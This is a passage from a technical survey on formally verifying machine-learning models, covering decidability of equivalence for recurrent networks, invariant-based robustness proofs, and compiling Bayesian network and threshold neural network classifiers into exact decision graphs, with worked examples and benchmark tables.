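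This does not make equality decidable. The network in the halting argument is consistent if its halting neuron stays at 1, because the probability of ending never falls below 1/3. If the program stops after 1,000 steps, no string's probability changes by more than 10⁻³⁰⁰. With c = 0.001, the algorithm finishes after ten strings and does not detect the change. Consistency is also undecidable for ReLU language models, as Chen and colleagues proved in 2018.

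Limiting string length makes every question decidable, but some remain hard. For ReLU language models in general, deciding exact equality on strings of up to m symbols is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Time here is measured against the number of digits in m, and 100 binary digits can encode a limit of about 10³⁰ symbols, so the result does not prevent checking strings of up to 20 symbols.

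For consistent models, deciding whether the largest difference exceeds c is NP-hard on strings of limited length. The proof starts from a logical formula with n yes-no variables and treats each string of n bits as an assignment. The more clauses of the formula a string satisfies, the higher the probability the automaton gives it. The network has no memory and outputs 0, 1 or the end marker with fixed probabilities, such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The largest difference between the automaton and the network exceeds a certain threshold only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can always decide that. Because the network is so simple, the result also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in two bits.

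With these probabilities, however, the threshold shrinks in proportion to 0.4ⁿ, so for 100 variables it is below 10⁻³⁹. Larger differences are much easier to find. A search for differences greater than c can skip any prefix whose probability is at most c under both models, because no continuation can be more likely than its prefix. Under each model, fewer than 1/c prefixes of any given length have a probability above c. For c = 0.001 and strings of up to 1,000 symbols, that leaves fewer than two million prefixes to extend across both models.

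### Real networks have finite precision

The undecidability results do not apply to networks run on real computers, which store each number in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can hold a stack of only about 12 base-4 digits. As Bergsträßer and colleagues point out, a network with D hidden units of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) hidden vectors and is therefore a finite automaton. An algorithm can decide whether it is equivalent to a DFA by exploring pairs of states.

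The reply is correct but rarely helps in practice. A network with 100 units of 32 bits can have up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁶³. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) excludes bit patterns for infinities and invalid results from its count, but for 100 units this removes only about a third of the states. The network may reach far fewer states than this bound, and its smallest equivalent DFA may have only three, but an analyst can't know that without exploring the states or finding some other proof.

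Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the difficulty is unavoidable for transformers. Deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts at least one string, or whether two of them are equivalent, is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, any algorithm for either problem therefore needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

Finite precision also stops helping if the system can store unlimited information outside the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* considers finite-state controllers that act on an unlimited grid, which can serve as a Turing machine's tape. No algorithm can compute a number of tests sufficient to show that two such controllers are equivalent.

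### Which architectures count

A bound of 2³²⁰⁰ does not distinguish a network that uses a few states from one that counts into the millions. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) classifies architectures by how the number of different hidden configurations grows with input length. It analyses saturated networks, whose squashing functions output only their extreme values.

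| Saturated architecture | Hidden configurations on strings of up to n symbols | Comparable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, GRU | at most a constant | finite automaton |
| LSTM, QRNN | polynomial in n | automaton with counters |
| Recurrent network with an added stack | exponential in n | automaton with a stack |

The simple network's hidden values are all −1 or 1, while a saturated GRU either keeps a hidden value or replaces it with another from a fixed set. An LSTM also has a separate memory value and can add 1 or −1 to it at each step. This lets it count, so it can recognize strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which no finite automaton can. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) uses the same measure and includes networks with a stack.

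The QRNN is a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few symbols. It can count, but it cannot change what it does when a count reaches zero. Merrill and colleagues tested this difference on the language of strings that begin with some a's, then the same number of b's, then anything. To recognize these strings, a network has to detect that the counts match and store that result. On strings of length 64, trained LSTMs and two-layer QRNNs made no mistakes, while single-layer QRNNs did no better than always giving the more common answer, as the theory predicts.

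The theorems cover only saturated networks, and trained networks also use values between the extremes. The activation function matters too. A simple recurrent network that uses ReLU instead of a squashing function can count, and with unlimited precision it can simulate a computer. Still, the hierarchy is a reasonable guide to when a small DFA might be exact. One might be exact for a GRU, and Casey's theorem gives a similar reason to think so for any network that is robust to noise. If an LSTM has learned to count, a DFA usually matches it only up to some count.

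Finite precision hardly changes this. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a counter that goes up by 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216 because the next whole number has no exact representation. The LSTM is then a finite automaton, but it behaves like an unbounded counter on any input an analyst is likely to test.

### A surrogate that contains all of the network's behaviour

A safety claim needs only an over-approximation, an automaton that accepts everything the network accepts, rather than an equivalent automaton. One way to prove that an automaton is an over-approximation is to assign each of its states a region of hidden space, then show that the network's start vector lies in the start state's region, that each symbol takes every vector in a state's region into the region of the automaton's next state, and that the network rejects at every vector in a rejecting state's region.

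The two-number network with the slightly wrong weight is a good test. Its new b is 2b + a + 1.001x − 1, cut off at 0 and 1, and it accepts if b is under 1/2. It wrongly rejects 1010101010, so the three-state automaton is not equivalent to it, but the following regions prove that the automaton contains all of its behaviour:

| State | Region | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start, accepting) | a = 0, any b from 0 to 1 | a is 0, so A | a is 1, so B |
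| B (accepting) | a = 1, any b from 0 to 1 | a is 0, so A | 2b + 1.001 is above 1, so b is 1: C |
| C (rejecting) | a = 0 or 1, b = 1 | 1 + a is at least 1, so b stays 1: C | 2.001 + a is above 1, so b stays 1: C |

The automaton is in state C after any string that contains 11, and the network rejects everywhere in C's region, so the network rejects all such strings of any length. The drift in b that caused errors in grid extraction does not matter here, because the regions for A and B allow b to take any value.

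Extraction by grid or clustering does not establish this kind of containment, because it follows only the vectors that occurred, not every vector in a region. Learning an automaton with L* does not guarantee it either, since the automaton may wrongly reject a string that nobody tried. A learned automaton could still suggest which states to look for, but the analyst would have to find regions that fit them. If a region's vectors can move into several other regions on the same symbol, the automaton needs a transition to each. The extra transitions can produce spurious counterexamples but do not invalidate a safety proof.

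Each check in the table concerns a single step, so an algorithm can decide it if the neurons are ReLUs and the regions are bounded by linear inequalities. Still, deciding whether a feed-forward ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the counting version of recurrent verification is #P-hard even for one time step, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula.

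### Proving properties of the network itself

Some methods skip the automaton and bound the hidden values directly. The simplest is unrolling, which copies the network for each time step and joins the copies into one large feed-forward network. This becomes impractical for long inputs.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, replace the copies with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In their example, a neuron adds each input to its stored value and replaces any negative result with 0. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the goal is to prove that the stored value stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the value before step t is at most 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1, when the value is 0, and each step adds at most 3, so the value after five steps is at most 15. The tool searches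 for such linear bounds automatically and checks them on a feed-forward network with only one more neuron than the original. On a small network with 180 time steps, it finished in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

LSTMs are harder to bound because they multiply squashed values, which produces curved surfaces. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVER, a verifier that encloses each surface between two planes. It fits a plane to sampled points, calculates the largest amount by which the surface crosses it, and shifts the plane by that amount so that the bound also holds between the samples. It then computes several valid planes for each operation and uses gradient descent to find the combination that best proves the property being checked.

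Loose bounds on one step make the bounds on later steps looser. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds by splitting cases. If a ReLU neuron's input can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the usual bounds on its output are two parallel lines that differ by 1/2. Treating negative and positive inputs separately makes the bounds exact in both cases. Each split can double the work, so they split only a few neurons, chosen by their estimated influence on the result.

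| Method | Networks tested | Time steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant inference | about 220 neurons, with 2 to 8 memory units per recurrent layer | 2 to 20 | proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness claims (67%) |
| PROVER, images | LSTM, one layer of 32 units | 4 and 7 | proved 91% and 63% of inputs robust |
| PROVER, spoken digits | LSTM, two layers of 32 units | 14.7 on average | proved up to twice as many inputs robust as without the gradient step |
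| Refinement, images | ReLU network, 32 hidden units | 8 and 32 | rescued 33 of 47 and 17 of 50 failed proofs |
| Refinement, pen strokes | ReLU network, 128 hidden units | 30 and 45 | rescued 4 of 50 and 6 of 50 failed proofs |

PROVER also handled a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units, so the number of time steps seems to limit it more than the number of neurons. Jacoby and colleagues likewise proved fewer claims for longer inputs, because their linear bounds keep growing while the neurons' actual values mostly do not. Lin and Hong count a rescue when splitting succeeds at the disturbance level where the basic method first fails. They raise the permitted disturbance in steps of 0.001, so a rescue may extend the proven range by very little.

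A network may still be robust when one of these methods fails to prove it, so the 931 claims that Jacoby and colleagues could not prove remain undecided. Unlike a PAC bound, a successful proof covers every permitted disturbance of the input, including the rarest. But all three evaluations concern only robustness around one given input, over a fixed number of steps. The claim that a network rejects every string containing 11 applies to strings of any length, so proving it requires an invariant that holds at every step, such as the regions for A, B and C.

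## Compiling a Bayesian network classifier into a decision graph

A classifier with a fixed list of discrete features has finitely many inputs. The undecidability results for recurrent networks therefore do not apply, and an algorithm can build a surrogate that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input. A Bayesian network classifier uses probabilities internally but answers only yes or no, so it defines a function from feature values to decisions, which *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* calls the decision function. Compiling the classifier means writing this function as a decision graph without listing all the inputs.

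### A classifier with three features

For example, suppose a naive Bayes classifier has three yes-no features and even prior odds. Feature 1 multiplies the odds of the class by 4 if present and by 1/4 if absent. Features 2 and 3 each multiply the odds by 2 if present and by 1/2 if absent. The classifier outputs yes if the posterior probability is at least 0.5, or equivalently if the odds are at least 1.

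| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Posterior odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 16 | yes |
| present | present | absent | 4 | yes |
| present | absent | present | 4 | yes |
| present | absent | absent | 1 | yes |
| absent | present | present | 1 | yes |
| absent | present | absent | 1/4 | no |
| absent | absent | present | 1/4 | no |
| absent | absent | absent | 1/16 | no |

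The decision function is "feature 1, or both 2 and 3", which is positive for five of the eight inputs. Its graph needs three tests. The graph tests feature 1 first, and the answer is yes if that feature is present. Otherwise it tests feature 2, and the answer is no if that feature is absent. If feature 2 is present, the graph tests feature 3, and the answer is yes if feature 3 is present and no if it is absent.

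### Intervals of odds

Chan and Darwiche's algorithm finds this graph without the table. It reads the features in a fixed order and tracks the running odds. Two partial inputs that fix the same features can share a node if their running odds lie in the same *equivalence interval*, a range in which changing the odds doesn't change the answer for any setting of the remaining features.

After features 1 and 2, only feature 3 remains, and it can double or halve the odds. The answer is yes if the running odds are at least 2 and no if they are below 1/2, whatever the value of feature 3. Otherwise, the answer depends on feature 3. The four possible partial inputs have odds of 8, 2, 1/2 and 1/8. Those with odds of 8 and 2 share a node because both lead to yes, so the graph needs three nodes at this depth instead of four.

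The algorithm explores one path to the end, then computes each node's interval from the intervals of its children. The "yes" leaf covers all odds from 1 upward, and the "no" leaf covers all odds below 1. For example, the path with odds of 1/2 reaches a node whose "present" edge leads to yes, so any odds x that share the node must satisfy 2x ≥ 1. Its "absent" edge leads to no, so they must also satisfy x/2 < 1. The interval therefore runs from 1/2 up to, but not including, 2. The algorithm stores the node with this interval. If another partial input of the same length has odds inside the interval, the algorithm links to the stored node instead of exploring further. Deleting tests that make no difference then leaves the three-test graph.

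The algorithm merges two partial inputs only when every completion gives them the same answer, so the graph's fidelity is 100% by construction, without relying on a test sample or ε. *A Symbolic Approach* describes a naive Bayes classifier that predicts a US Congress member's party from 16 votes. The classifier is 91.0% accurate, and its 630-node OBDD makes the same decision on all 65,536 possible voting records, including those the classifier gets wrong. The one practical risk is rounding. Two inputs in the three-feature example have odds of exactly 1, and a program that stores odds as rounded logarithms could put them on the wrong side of the threshold.

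The interval at the root shows how far the prior can move before any decision changes. In the three-feature example it runs from 1 to 4, so the prior probability could rise from 0.5 to just under 0.8 without changing a decision, but any decrease would change two. The pregnancy classifier with three tests is less sensitive to its prior, which is 0.87. Chan and Darwiche calculate that this prior could lie anywhere from 0.684 to 0.970 without changing a decision.

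The same method shows how far a feature's reliability can change without affecting any decision. The urine test in the pregnancy classifier misses 27% of pregnancies and gives a false positive in 10.7% of other cases. Replacing it with a test that cut these rates to 10% and 5% would not change any decision. Comparing decision graphs can also show whether two classifiers are equivalent, for example before and after the parameters are rounded. If both graphs use the same feature order, the comparison takes time proportional to their combined size.

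### How large the graphs become

The number of nodes at each depth has two limits. The first is the number of partial inputs, which is at most 2ᵏ after k yes-no features. The second comes from the n − k remaining features. Each of their 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations has one value of the running odds at which the answer flips, and these values divide the odds into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 intervals. The first limit grows with depth while the second shrinks, and they cross about halfway down, so the whole graph has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. If features have up to b values, the bound is of order b^(n/2), and the running time is at most n times that.

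For 30 yes-no features, the bound is 98,317 nodes, compared with about a billion possible inputs. The bound rises to about 100 million nodes for 50 features and 3.4 × 10^15 for 100. Chan and Darwiche expected the guarantee to be useful in practice up to roughly 50 features.

Classifiers with random parameters come fairly close to the bound. With 30 features, their graphs had 66,160 nodes on average in a random feature order. Sorting the features from the weakest influence on the odds to the strongest reduced this to 50,100, and the reverse order did almost equally well. Classifiers trained on real data gave much smaller graphs relative to the bound:

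| Data set | Features | Possible inputs | Bound on nodes | Smallest graph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10^10 | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 10^11 | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10^14 | 10^8 | 43,638 |

Chan and Darwiche explain that many of the trained classifiers' conditional probabilities are 0 or 1, as in the mushroom classifier, so a single feature value can determine the class. Building a graph of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds. They tried about 100 feature orders for each data set, and the largest graph was at most about twice the size of the smallest. Feature order mattered far less than in Bryant's example, where a bad order makes the diagram exponentially larger.

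No algorithm is likely to avoid the exponential worst case, because compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. The proof in *A Symbolic Approach* uses the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. It builds a classifier with even prior odds and one feature for each number. Each feature adds its number to the log-odds if present and subtracts it if absent. Every input then represents a way to split the list, and an equal split has log-odds of exactly 0. Reversing all the features reverses the sign of the log-odds, so exactly half of the inputs are above 0 if no equal split exists, and fewer than half are if one does. Counting the positive inputs of an OBDD takes time proportional to its size, so a fast compiler would give a fast solution to the splitting problem.

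### When features depend on one another

In a naive Bayes classifier, one number summarizes all the features read so far. A single number is not enough if the features are related in ways that the class does not explain. For example, two symptoms may both come from an infection that the network includes as a hidden variable. Observing one symptom then changes how much evidence the other provides about the class.

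*A Symbolic Approach* extends compilation to latent-tree classifiers, in which the class is the root of a tree, the features are its leaves, and hidden variables lie between them. The algorithm reads all the features in one branch before it tries to merge nodes, because a fully read branch affects the rest of the tree only through the variable where it joins. It always picks the smallest branch available, which holds at most half of the unread features. With 20 yes-no features, there can be 2^10 nodes after the first ten features, and reading a branch of five more without merging can raise the number to 2^15. For n features with b values each, the bound on the number of nodes is of order b^(3n/4), compared with b^(n/2) for naive Bayes.

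*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) removed the restriction to trees. Its method looks for a hidden yes-no variable that separates the features already read from the rest. Once its value is fixed, neither the class nor the earlier features provide any further information about the unread ones. Reading some features then leaves a smaller classifier, or *sub-classifier*, which the algorithm compiles only if it has not already compiled an equivalent one.

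Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It has four features, A, G, F and M, and two hidden variables, N₁ and N₂. A depends only on the class, and N₁ separates the class and A from the other three features. After reading A, the classifier compares how likely the values of G, F and M are with N₁ true and with N₁ false. It outputs yes if the ratio of the first likelihood to the second reaches a cut-off, which is 0.78 if A is present and 1.67 if A is absent. Of the eight combinations of G, F and M, only "F present, G and M absent" has a ratio between the cut-offs, at 1.35. The sub-classifiers for A present and A absent therefore disagree only on that combination, so they need separate nodes. If no combination had fallen between the cut-offs, both values of A would have led to the same node. The complete decision function is "F, and at least one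 of A, G and M".

The algorithm arranges the features in a *block ordering*, a sequence of groups with a separating yes-no variable at each boundary. It can merge sub-classifiers only at these boundaries. Within a block it tries every combination of values, so a block of p yes-no features can multiply the number of nodes by 2ᵖ. If a network has many small blocks, the graph can be as small as for naive Bayes, and Shih proves a bound of order 2^(n/2) for two such families. If no variable separates the features, they all form one block and the algorithm must try every input. Each new sub-classifier also requires exact probability calculations in the original network, which take a lot of computation when the network is densely connected.

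In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) used the 2019 compiler on five public networks. Compilation took from 2 seconds for a network with 3 variables to 280 seconds for one with 76, whose graph had 260 nodes. They then translated the graphs into Boolean formulas and checked properties with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. A check took 6.6 seconds or less on average, so the time spent compiling is worthwhile if an analyst has many properties to check.

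They also trained ten classifiers on 10,000 credit records and wrote eleven rules describing applicants who should always receive a positive rating. One classifier obeyed seven of the rules, and five obeyed none. Test accuracy did not reflect these differences. It was between 68% and 72% for all ten, and one of the classifiers that broke every rule was slightly more accurate than the one that obeyed seven. To obey a rule, a classifier must give a positive rating for every combination of feature values the rule allows, including combinations that may never occur in a real applicant. A single failure breaks a rule, so a broken rule does not show how often the classifier goes wrong.

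### Stopping as soon as the answer is settled

The algorithm in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) checks whether the features read so far already determine the class, instead of looking for equivalent sub-classifiers.

The algorithm starts from a jointree, a standard structure for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks. It arranges overlapping clusters of variables in a tree. The variables that two neighbouring clusters share form a separator. Once their values are fixed, the variables on one side are independent of those on the other. The *feature tree* is a connected part of the jointree that contains the class and all the features. A separator can contain several variables with any number of values, whereas block orderings need a single yes-no variable at each boundary.

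Suppose the features read so far have values u, and a separator S that contains neither the class nor any feature lies between them and the unread features. To compare class i with class j, the algorithm computes one number for each possible state s of the separator:

Δ(s) = P(i, u, s) − P(j, u, s).

These numbers form the *difference factor*. If the unread features have values v, the final difference between the two classes is the sum of Δ(s)P(v | s) over all states s. The probabilities P(v | s) cannot be negative, so if every Δ(s) is positive, class i beats class j whatever the unread features are. If every Δ(s) is zero or negative, class i cannot beat class j.

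In Shih's network, N₂ separates M from the other features. Calculating the difference between yes and no from the network's probability tables gives, for three partial inputs:

| Features read so far | Δ if N₂ is true | Δ if N₂ is false | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, G and F present | +0.0641 | +0.0060 | yes, whatever M is |
| F present, A and G absent | +0.0039 | −0.0017 | depends on M |
| G and F present, A absent | +0.0134 | −0.0003 | yes, whatever M is |

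The algorithm settles the first case without reading M. In the second case, M affects the result, so the algorithm has to continue. In the third, M makes no difference, but the algorithm still tries both values of M because the signs are mixed. The test can therefore miss cases that are already settled, but it never settles one wrongly.

With more than two classes, an input belongs to class i only if i scores higher than every other class. A partial input is outside class i as soon as the difference factor for one other class has no positive entries, and inside it once the factors for all other classes have only positive entries. The algorithm repeats the compilation for each class. Earlier compilers for Bayesian networks handled only two classes. Chan and Darwiche had sketched an extension to more classes that would replace the intervals with regions whose dimension is one less than the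 number of classes.

The output is a formula of ANDs and ORs rather than a decision graph, with negation applied only to single features. It is *OR-decomposable*, meaning that the parts joined by an OR share no features. To get this property, the algorithm first builds a formula for the inputs outside the class, in which the parts joined by an AND share no features. It then negates that formula, which swaps ANDs and ORs. In the three-feature example, the formula for the inputs outside the class is "(not 1) and ((not 2) or (2 and (not 3)))". Negating it gives "1 or (2 and ((not 2) or 3))", where the parts joined by each OR share no features. Programs can compute the reasons for a decision quickly from such formulas.

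An OBDD converts easily into an OR-decomposable formula of the same size, so OR-decomposability alone is not an advantage over the earlier compilers. The new formulas also lack the unique form of an OBDD, so an analyst who mainly wants to know whether two classifiers are identical may still prefer an OBDD.

### The 554 benchmark problems

Zhang and Darwiche compared their algorithm with the 2019 compiler on 554 problems from five networks, with 13 to 30 features each. Within four hours per problem, the new algorithm solved 492 and the older one 166. For four problems with 22 features that the 2019 paper had also reported, the results were:

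| Class variable | 2019 nodes | 2026 nodes | 2019 time (s) | 2026 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 47 | 5 | 11,708 | 12 |
| CNBG | 2,893 | 2,453 | 24,374 | 30 |
| VKE | 2,107 | 1,725 | 27,495 | 262 |
| MDA | 5,454 | 2,894 | 26,614 | 1,936 |

The formula for CNBG represents 1,719,892 positive inputs out of about 4.2 million with 2,453 nodes. The older program's times in this table appear to come from the 2019 paper rather than a new run, so newer hardware may account for part of the difference. The comparison on 554 problems avoids this weakness because both programs ran on the same kind of processor. The new program is also written in Python, which is usually slower than Java, the language of the older program.

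All 554 problems had two classes, because the 2019 compiler cannot handle more. The paper's only multi-class case is an illustration with three disease types and 18 possible inputs, so the algorithm's scaling to several classes is largely untested.

The algorithm is faster, but its worst-case guarantee is no better. If the sign test never succeeds, the algorithm examines every input. This happens with naive Bayes classifiers, where every separator contains the class and the test does not apply. The 2003 algorithm remains the better choice for these classifiers because its bound is of order 2^(n/2).

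### Where exact compilation breaks down

The number of features is the most obvious limit. Even the new algorithm left 62 of the 554 problems unsolved after four hours, although none had more than 30 features. For larger classifiers, whether compilation finishes depends on the network's structure and probabilities, and an analyst generally cannot predict it. The feature order can also matter, and in networks with dependent features the compiler cannot choose it freely, because the order must follow the blocks or the tree.

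Compilation also requires discrete features. Some models can be discretized without changing their decisions. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that tests age only at 18 and 40, so three age ranges reproduce its decisions exactly. A Bayesian classifier that treats age as continuous has no such fixed cut-offs. Its odds change gradually with age, and the age at which its decision flips can differ for every combination of the other features. If an analyst divides age into ranges, the graph is exact for the classifier that uses the ranges, but not for the original. Finer ranges reduce the difference but rapidly increase b^(n/2), which for 20 features is about 1,000 with two values per feature and 10 billion with ten.

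The graph also depends on the threshold. In the three-feature example, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.5 gives the same decision function. Raising it to 0.51 changes the function to "feature 1, and at least one of 2 and 3", which has three positive inputs instead of five. Replacing "at least 0.5" with "more than 0.5" has the same effect. Chan and Darwiche use "at least", while Zhang and Darwiche use "more than" for two classes. The pregnancy classifier is again less sensitive. No combination of test results gives a probability between about 0.65 and 0.965, so every threshold in that range produces the same graph.

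A bank or clinic that regularly adjusts its threshold may therefore need to recompile the classifier each time. It may also need to recompile after retraining, unless only one parameter changes and it stays within its permitted interval.

### Small diagrams with a bounded error

For some naive Bayes classifiers, every exact OBDD is exponentially large, whatever the feature order. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, therefore approximate the classifier to guarantee a small OBDD. Their result covers tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers with binary features, in which each feature may depend on one other feature as well as on the class. For any ε > 0, their algorithm builds an OBDD that disagrees with the classifier with probability at most ε. The OBDD's size and the time to build it are polynomial in the number of features, the number of digits in the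 probabilities, and 1/ε.

The construction starts from an exact diagram whose nodes store a running total of the log-odds. Because features depend on one another, each node must also store the values of some earlier features that affect later ones. If the n features are tested in a good order, each node stores at most about 1.26 log₂ n such values, or eight for 100 features. Among nodes at the same depth with the same stored feature values, a higher total can only lead to more yes answers.

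The algorithm keeps only some of the totals and redirects every edge to the nearest kept total that is equal or higher. It spaces the kept totals so that each redirection raises the probability of a yes by a factor of at most 1 + δ, where δ is proportional to ε/n. Over all n features, these factors multiply to at most 1 + ε. The algorithm finds the totals to keep by binary search, without building the full exact diagram.

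In the three-feature example, the running odds are 1/2 if feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is present. Redirecting this path to the node for odds of 2 makes the answer yes without testing feature 3. The function becomes "feature 1 or feature 2", which needs only two tests. It is wrong only on the input where feature 2 alone is present, which occurs one time in nine under the probabilities implied by the classifier. A permitted error of 1% would rule out this redirection, and a graph this small could not be simplified in any other way.

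The construction redirects edges only toward higher totals, so the diagram accepts every input the classifier accepts and possibly more, which makes it an over-approximation. A proof that the diagram never approves a certain kind of applicant therefore holds for the classifier on every input, not just with probability 1 − ε. The construction also limits the wrongly accepted inputs to a small fraction of the correctly accepted ones, so the bound stays informative even when accepted inputs are rare.

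The probability of error is calculated over the input distribution defined by the network's own tables. If those tables give some combination of features too low a probability, the diagram may be wrong on real cases at a rate above ε. Chubarian and Turán prove their result but do not test it on any classifier, so it is not yet clear how small these diagrams are in practice. A polynomial bound can still allow a very large diagram, and the exact compilers sometimes produce diagrams with only a few thousand nodes.

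## Compiling a neural network into a decision graph

A neuron with a step activation outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and no otherwise. For example, a neuron might have three inputs, each +1 if a feature is present and −1 if it is absent, with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0. Feature 1 alone gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron outputs yes. Features 2 and 3 without feature 1 also give 0, but either of them alone gives −2. The neuron therefore computes "feature 1, or both 2 and 3", the same function as the naive Bayes classifier whose features multiply or divide the odds by 4, 2 and 2. The neuron's sums are the base-2 logarithms of that classifier's odds, so a compiler for naive Bayes classifiers also works for the neuron.

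### One neuron

Whole-number weights make the compilation simpler. The algorithm reads the inputs in a fixed order and tracks the sum so far. Two partial inputs with the same length and sum can share a node, because the remaining inputs add the same amounts to both. If a neuron has 100 binary inputs and all its weights are +1 or −1, the sum after k inputs has only k + 1 possible values. The graph then has at most 5,050 test nodes, although there are about 10^30 possible input combinations.

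The running time is of order nW, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is called pseudo-polynomial because it grows with the size of the weights, not just with the number of digits needed to write them down. Adding one decimal digit of precision to every weight makes W ten times as large.

When a neuron has large weights, the size of its graph can depend heavily on the order in which the inputs are read. Consider a neuron that outputs yes if one ten-bit number is at least as large as another. It has weights 512, 256, …, 1 on the bits of the first number and the corresponding negative weights on the bits of the second. A graph that reads the whole first number before the second must distinguish all 1,024 possible values of the first, which takes more than 2,000 nodes. Adding one bit to each number roughly doubles the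 node count. A graph that alternates between the two numbers, starting with their highest bits, needs only 29 nodes. For some neurons, however, every order gives an exponentially large OBDD, and the same is true of the naive Bayes classifiers that compute the same functions.

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers. Darwiche describes a workaround that multiplies them all by a constant and drops the decimals. This can change the function the neuron computes. With weights of 0.5, 0.255 and 0.249 and a threshold of 0, a neuron outputs yes when at least two of its three features are present. Multiplying by 100 and truncating gives 50, 25 and 24, and the neuron now outputs yes exactly when feature 1 is present. This changes two of the eight decisions, so the graph is exact only for the truncated neuron.

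### From neurons to a network

If a network's inputs are yes-no and every neuron has a step activation, every signal in it is also yes or no. The network is then a Boolean circuit whose parts are neurons. Choi, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits*, and Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2020) use this to compile whole networks. They turn each neuron into a decision graph and each graph into a small circuit. A node that tests a feature becomes "the feature is present and the first branch gives yes, or it is absent and the second branch gives yes". They then connect the circuits in the same way as the neurons.

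Suppose one hidden neuron computes "feature 1, or both 2 and 3" and another computes "all three". The output neuron outputs yes if the first hidden neuron outputs yes and the second outputs no. The network therefore outputs yes if feature 1 is present or features 2 and 3 both are, but not if all three are. No single neuron can compute this function. Its OBDD has five test nodes, two more than the OBDD of either hidden neuron.

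The connected circuit is exact and only as large as the sum of its parts, but questions about it are still not easy to answer. Deciding whether any input produces a yes is a satisfiability problem, and counting such inputs is harder. To answer these questions quickly, an analyst has to convert the circuit into a decision diagram by combining the diagrams of its parts one pair at a time. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, note that each combination takes time proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Over a long series of combinations, the diagram can grow exponentially.

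A more compact target helps. The sentential decision diagram, or SDD, generalizes the OBDD by branching on a group of variables instead of one variable. It splits the variables into two groups and writes the function as

(g₀ and h₀) or (g₁ and h₁) or … or (gₘ and hₘ),

where each g depends only on the first group and each h only on the second. Exactly one of the g's is true for any input. Each part is then split again in the same way. An OBDD is the special case in which the first group always has a single variable. For the network above, one can put features 2 and 3 in the first group and feature 1 in the second. The function becomes "(2 and 3) and (not 1), or not (2 and 3) and 1", so the top node branches on whether features 2 and 3 are both present. Shih notes that SDDs support almost all the operations that are fast on OBDDs. For some functions they are exponentially smaller.

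### Networks that read digits

The experiments mostly use scanned handwritten digits, reduced to black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Shih describes a typical network that distinguishes 0 from 8. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 × 7 grid. A 2 × 2 filter reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, and a final neuron takes all nine values as input. The network has 256 inputs but only 59 neurons, and each neuron takes at most nine inputs. The individual neurons are therefore easy to compile, but combining them is difficult.

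Tang and colleagues trained ten networks of similar design to distinguish 0 from 1 and compared four ways of compiling the neurons. They measured the size of the resulting circuit and the time a SAT-based search took to find how many pixels one must flip to change the network's decision. The averages over the ten networks were:

| Method for each neuron | Gates in the circuit | Time for the robustness search (s) |
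|---|---|---|
| Boosting, aligned diagram | 3,226 | 4,908 |
| Boosting, earlier version | 4,283 | 7,654 |
| OBDD, best of 100 random orders | 5,093 | 6,412 |
| Whole-number weights, two digits | 45,150 | over 36,000 |

The circuits in the last row are probably large because partial inputs are merged only when their sums are equal. Few sums are equal after truncation to two digits, and with four digits the average rises to 57,246 gates. But the reduced OBDD of a function is unique for a given variable order, so merging equivalent nodes afterward should remove most of the difference. The second and third rows show that fewer gates do not guarantee a faster search.

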